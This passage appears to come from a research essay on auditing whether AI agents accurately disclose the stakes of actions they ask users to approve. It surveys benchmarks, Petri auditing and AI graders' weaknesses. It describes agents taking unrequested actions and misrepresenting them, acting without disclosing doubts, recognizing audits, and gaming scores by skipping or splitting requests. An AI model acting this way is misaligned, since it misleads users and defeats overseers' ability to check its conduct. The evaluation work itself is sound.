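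The prompts were meant to provoke bad behavior, so 48% isn't the rate in ordinary use. Newer models have also replaced all 14 models tested. None of the six categories covers understated stakes. Each test consists of one user message and one reply, so it can't cover an agent that asks for permission halfway through a task.

The later benchmarks *SusBench* (2025) and *DECEPTICON* (2025) test whether AI agents fall for deceptive design on websites. *DECEPTICON* compares its artificial web pages with copies that lack the deceptive design, much as an auditor would compare the original and informed wordings.

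Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, can test longer interactions. A researcher describes a scenario in a paragraph. An AI auditor then plays the user, simulates the environment and converses with the model under test, and an AI judge scores the transcript. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each of two AI auditors ran 181 scenarios on every model, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely deceived users. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked about them.

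The *Scorer* section of Petri's documentation lists 36 default scoring dimensions. One covers intentional deception of the user, so it would miss an assistant that misstated the stakes because it had misjudged them. Another records whether the scenario is high-stakes, but not whether the model told the user so. Researchers can add their own dimensions, and one for stake disclosure might read, "Rate how far the target's request would lead a reasonable user to expect smaller or larger consequences than the records show." The documentation advises checking the judge's scores on any new dimension by hand.

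Unlike Petri, experiments on manipulation measure effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measures separately how often an AI uses manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs or behavior change. An audit of stake disclosure needs both kinds of measurement, because how badly a request is worded may not predict how many decisions it changes. But these studies examine attempts to persuade, and an assistant can understate the stakes without trying to persuade anyone.

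*DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents should ask, using matched cases such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. Some cases combine alarming wording with harmless consequences. The benchmark scores the decision to ask but not the content of the question. Three computer science students who labeled the cases agreed only moderately about when the agent should simply act (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Auditors should expect similar disagreement about which consequences are material, and should use several readers for each request.

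*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing disclosure. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but the search shows only one reservation while reporting that two match. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 usually acted on such tasks anyway. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never acted. In a version where the agent could undo its action, 12 earlier agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted. The newest models were not tested on that version, so the results don't show whether they disclose such doubts.

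*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing measure. The study marked the points in customer-service conversations where the user had to decide something. At each point, annotators recorded which of five kinds of information the agent had disclosed, including constraints and consequences, and they had to identify the exact words that disclosed it. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose. The agent asked for the reason but didn't mention that it could cancel only the entire order, and the customer agreed.

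Li and colleagues then took failed conversations and rewrote the agent's message at the last such point before it changed anything. Adding the missing facts corrected the agent's first wrong change in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. The two rewrites improved the final outcome about equally often (20% and 19%). The facts seem to have helped with the agent's next change, but a language model played the customer, so the experiment can't show how real people would respond.

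An audit could use this method for much of its scoring. The method's main weakness is that annotators often couldn't tell whether a stated consequence was true, because they did not see the agent's commands or their results. They would count a false "You can undo this" as disclosure.

### What AI graders can and can't do

Human readers are expensive, but an AI grader could compare thousands of requests with the corresponding records overnight. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full default run of more than 170 scenarios typically takes a few hours.

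An AI grader may miss the same problems as the model it checks. If both were trained on similar text, both may treat "Tidy up old files?" as a clear way to ask about deletion, especially if the grader has already seen the delete command. Graders may also favor models from the same company. Kran and colleagues found that their Gemini grader rated Gemini models less deceptive on brand bias than the Claude and GPT graders did. Using graders from several companies helps, but not with mistakes that all of them make.

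Graders can also refuse to rate the most serious cases. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly because they involved cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An auditor who drops unrated transcripts may lose some of the highest-stakes requests.

Omissions are hard to detect because the text contains nothing to flag. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that chatbots' answers to mental health questions left out important information more often than they made something up, and argues that users find omissions harder to recognize. An AI grader that reads only the request has the same difficulty, so it also needs to read the records.

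*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) measured how well AI judges detect manipulative answers. When the prompt described the type of manipulation, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. With only a general instruction to look for manipulation, GPT-4.1 missed 20% and OpenAI's o3 missed 52%. GPT-5.4, a newer model, missed 27%.

Half of the answers in that test were manipulative, which makes the judges look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose GPT-4.1 detected understated requests as well as it detected a named type of manipulation, and 100 of 10,000 requests understated the stakes. It would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, so the share of its flags that were correct would be

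88 ÷ (88 + 990) ≈ 8%

The grader would cut the human reading from 10,000 requests to the 1,078 it flagged, but it would miss 12 misleading ones. An auditor who reported all 1,078 as misleading would be badly wrong, so AI graders are better for choosing which requests people should read than for deciding which are misleading. People should also read a random sample of the requests the grader passed, to estimate how many misleading ones it misses.

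Auditors can test the grader with planted cases. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with deliberately hidden behaviors, so researchers know what there is to find. For stake disclosure, an auditor could add 50 requests with known omissions and 50 accurate ones to the requests being graded. The accurate ones should include some about dangerous actions, since a grader may flag any request containing the word "delete".

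### Who could audit, and with what access

The developer's own staff have the best access but also the strongest motive not to find problems. Evaluation groups and government bodies are more independent. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the testing tool Petri to check whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the industry will see its results as neutral. Even with a more independent tool, outside auditors still need the developer's data.

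A full audit requires a sample of real requests, the conversations before them, records of what the agent did, and the product's standing instructions to the model. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test chatbots with their private instructions. Access to such material also makes simulated tests more convincing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code from actual deployments. The auditor's average score for how closely its transcripts resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly.

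Real requests contain private information, such as the names of tax files. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, use only requests from people who agreed to take part, and have someone replace the names before readers see the requests. People who agree may differ from other users, but accepting that risk is better than publishing people's financial details without their consent.

Companies that use AI agents could also run audits. A software firm has its developers' approval prompts, its own backups and a good idea of how much harm each mistake would do. It doesn't need the AI company's permission to test whether its staff understand what they approve. Several firms that pooled their results could have a large enough sample to compare products. An outsider with no special access can install the assistant on a test computer filled with invented tax records and carry out every step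 except sampling real requests.

### Gaming the audit

If the auditor checks only whether a request contains the material facts, the developer can put them in a gray paragraph that nobody reads. Amazon's sign-up page showed the price of Prime in small print at the bottom. An auditor who tests readers' beliefs under realistic conditions will catch this, because the extra paragraph won't change what readers expect to happen. A developer who adds loud warnings to every request should also fail the audit, as long as the auditor counts overstated stakes and actions people wrongly refuse as errors.

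A model may also recognize the audit and ask better questions than usual. Auditors can reduce this risk by sampling requests that users received before anyone announced the audit. For new tests, they can publish the method but keep the scenarios secret and replace them each time. Otherwise the developer could train the model on those exact scenarios without improving its other requests.

The developer could influence the result by handing over a flattering sample of logs or by helping to write the informed wording so that it barely differs from the original. The auditor should choose the sample, and someone with no stake in the result should write the wording. The material the auditor receives can matter even when nobody intends to mislead. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the behavior an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context the auditor gets.

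If an audit scores only requests, an assistant can improve its score most easily by making fewer of them. For example, an assistant that deletes a folder without asking has made no misleading request. The audit must therefore also cover actions the assistant took without permission, and count those that a reasonable user would have wanted to hear about first.

An assistant could also split one large action into many small ones. If it asks "Delete 4 files?" 53 times, every question may be accurate, yet the user may not realize that the whole folder is being deleted. To catch this, the auditor should sample whole tasks as well as single requests, and ask users at the end of each task what they think they have agreed to.
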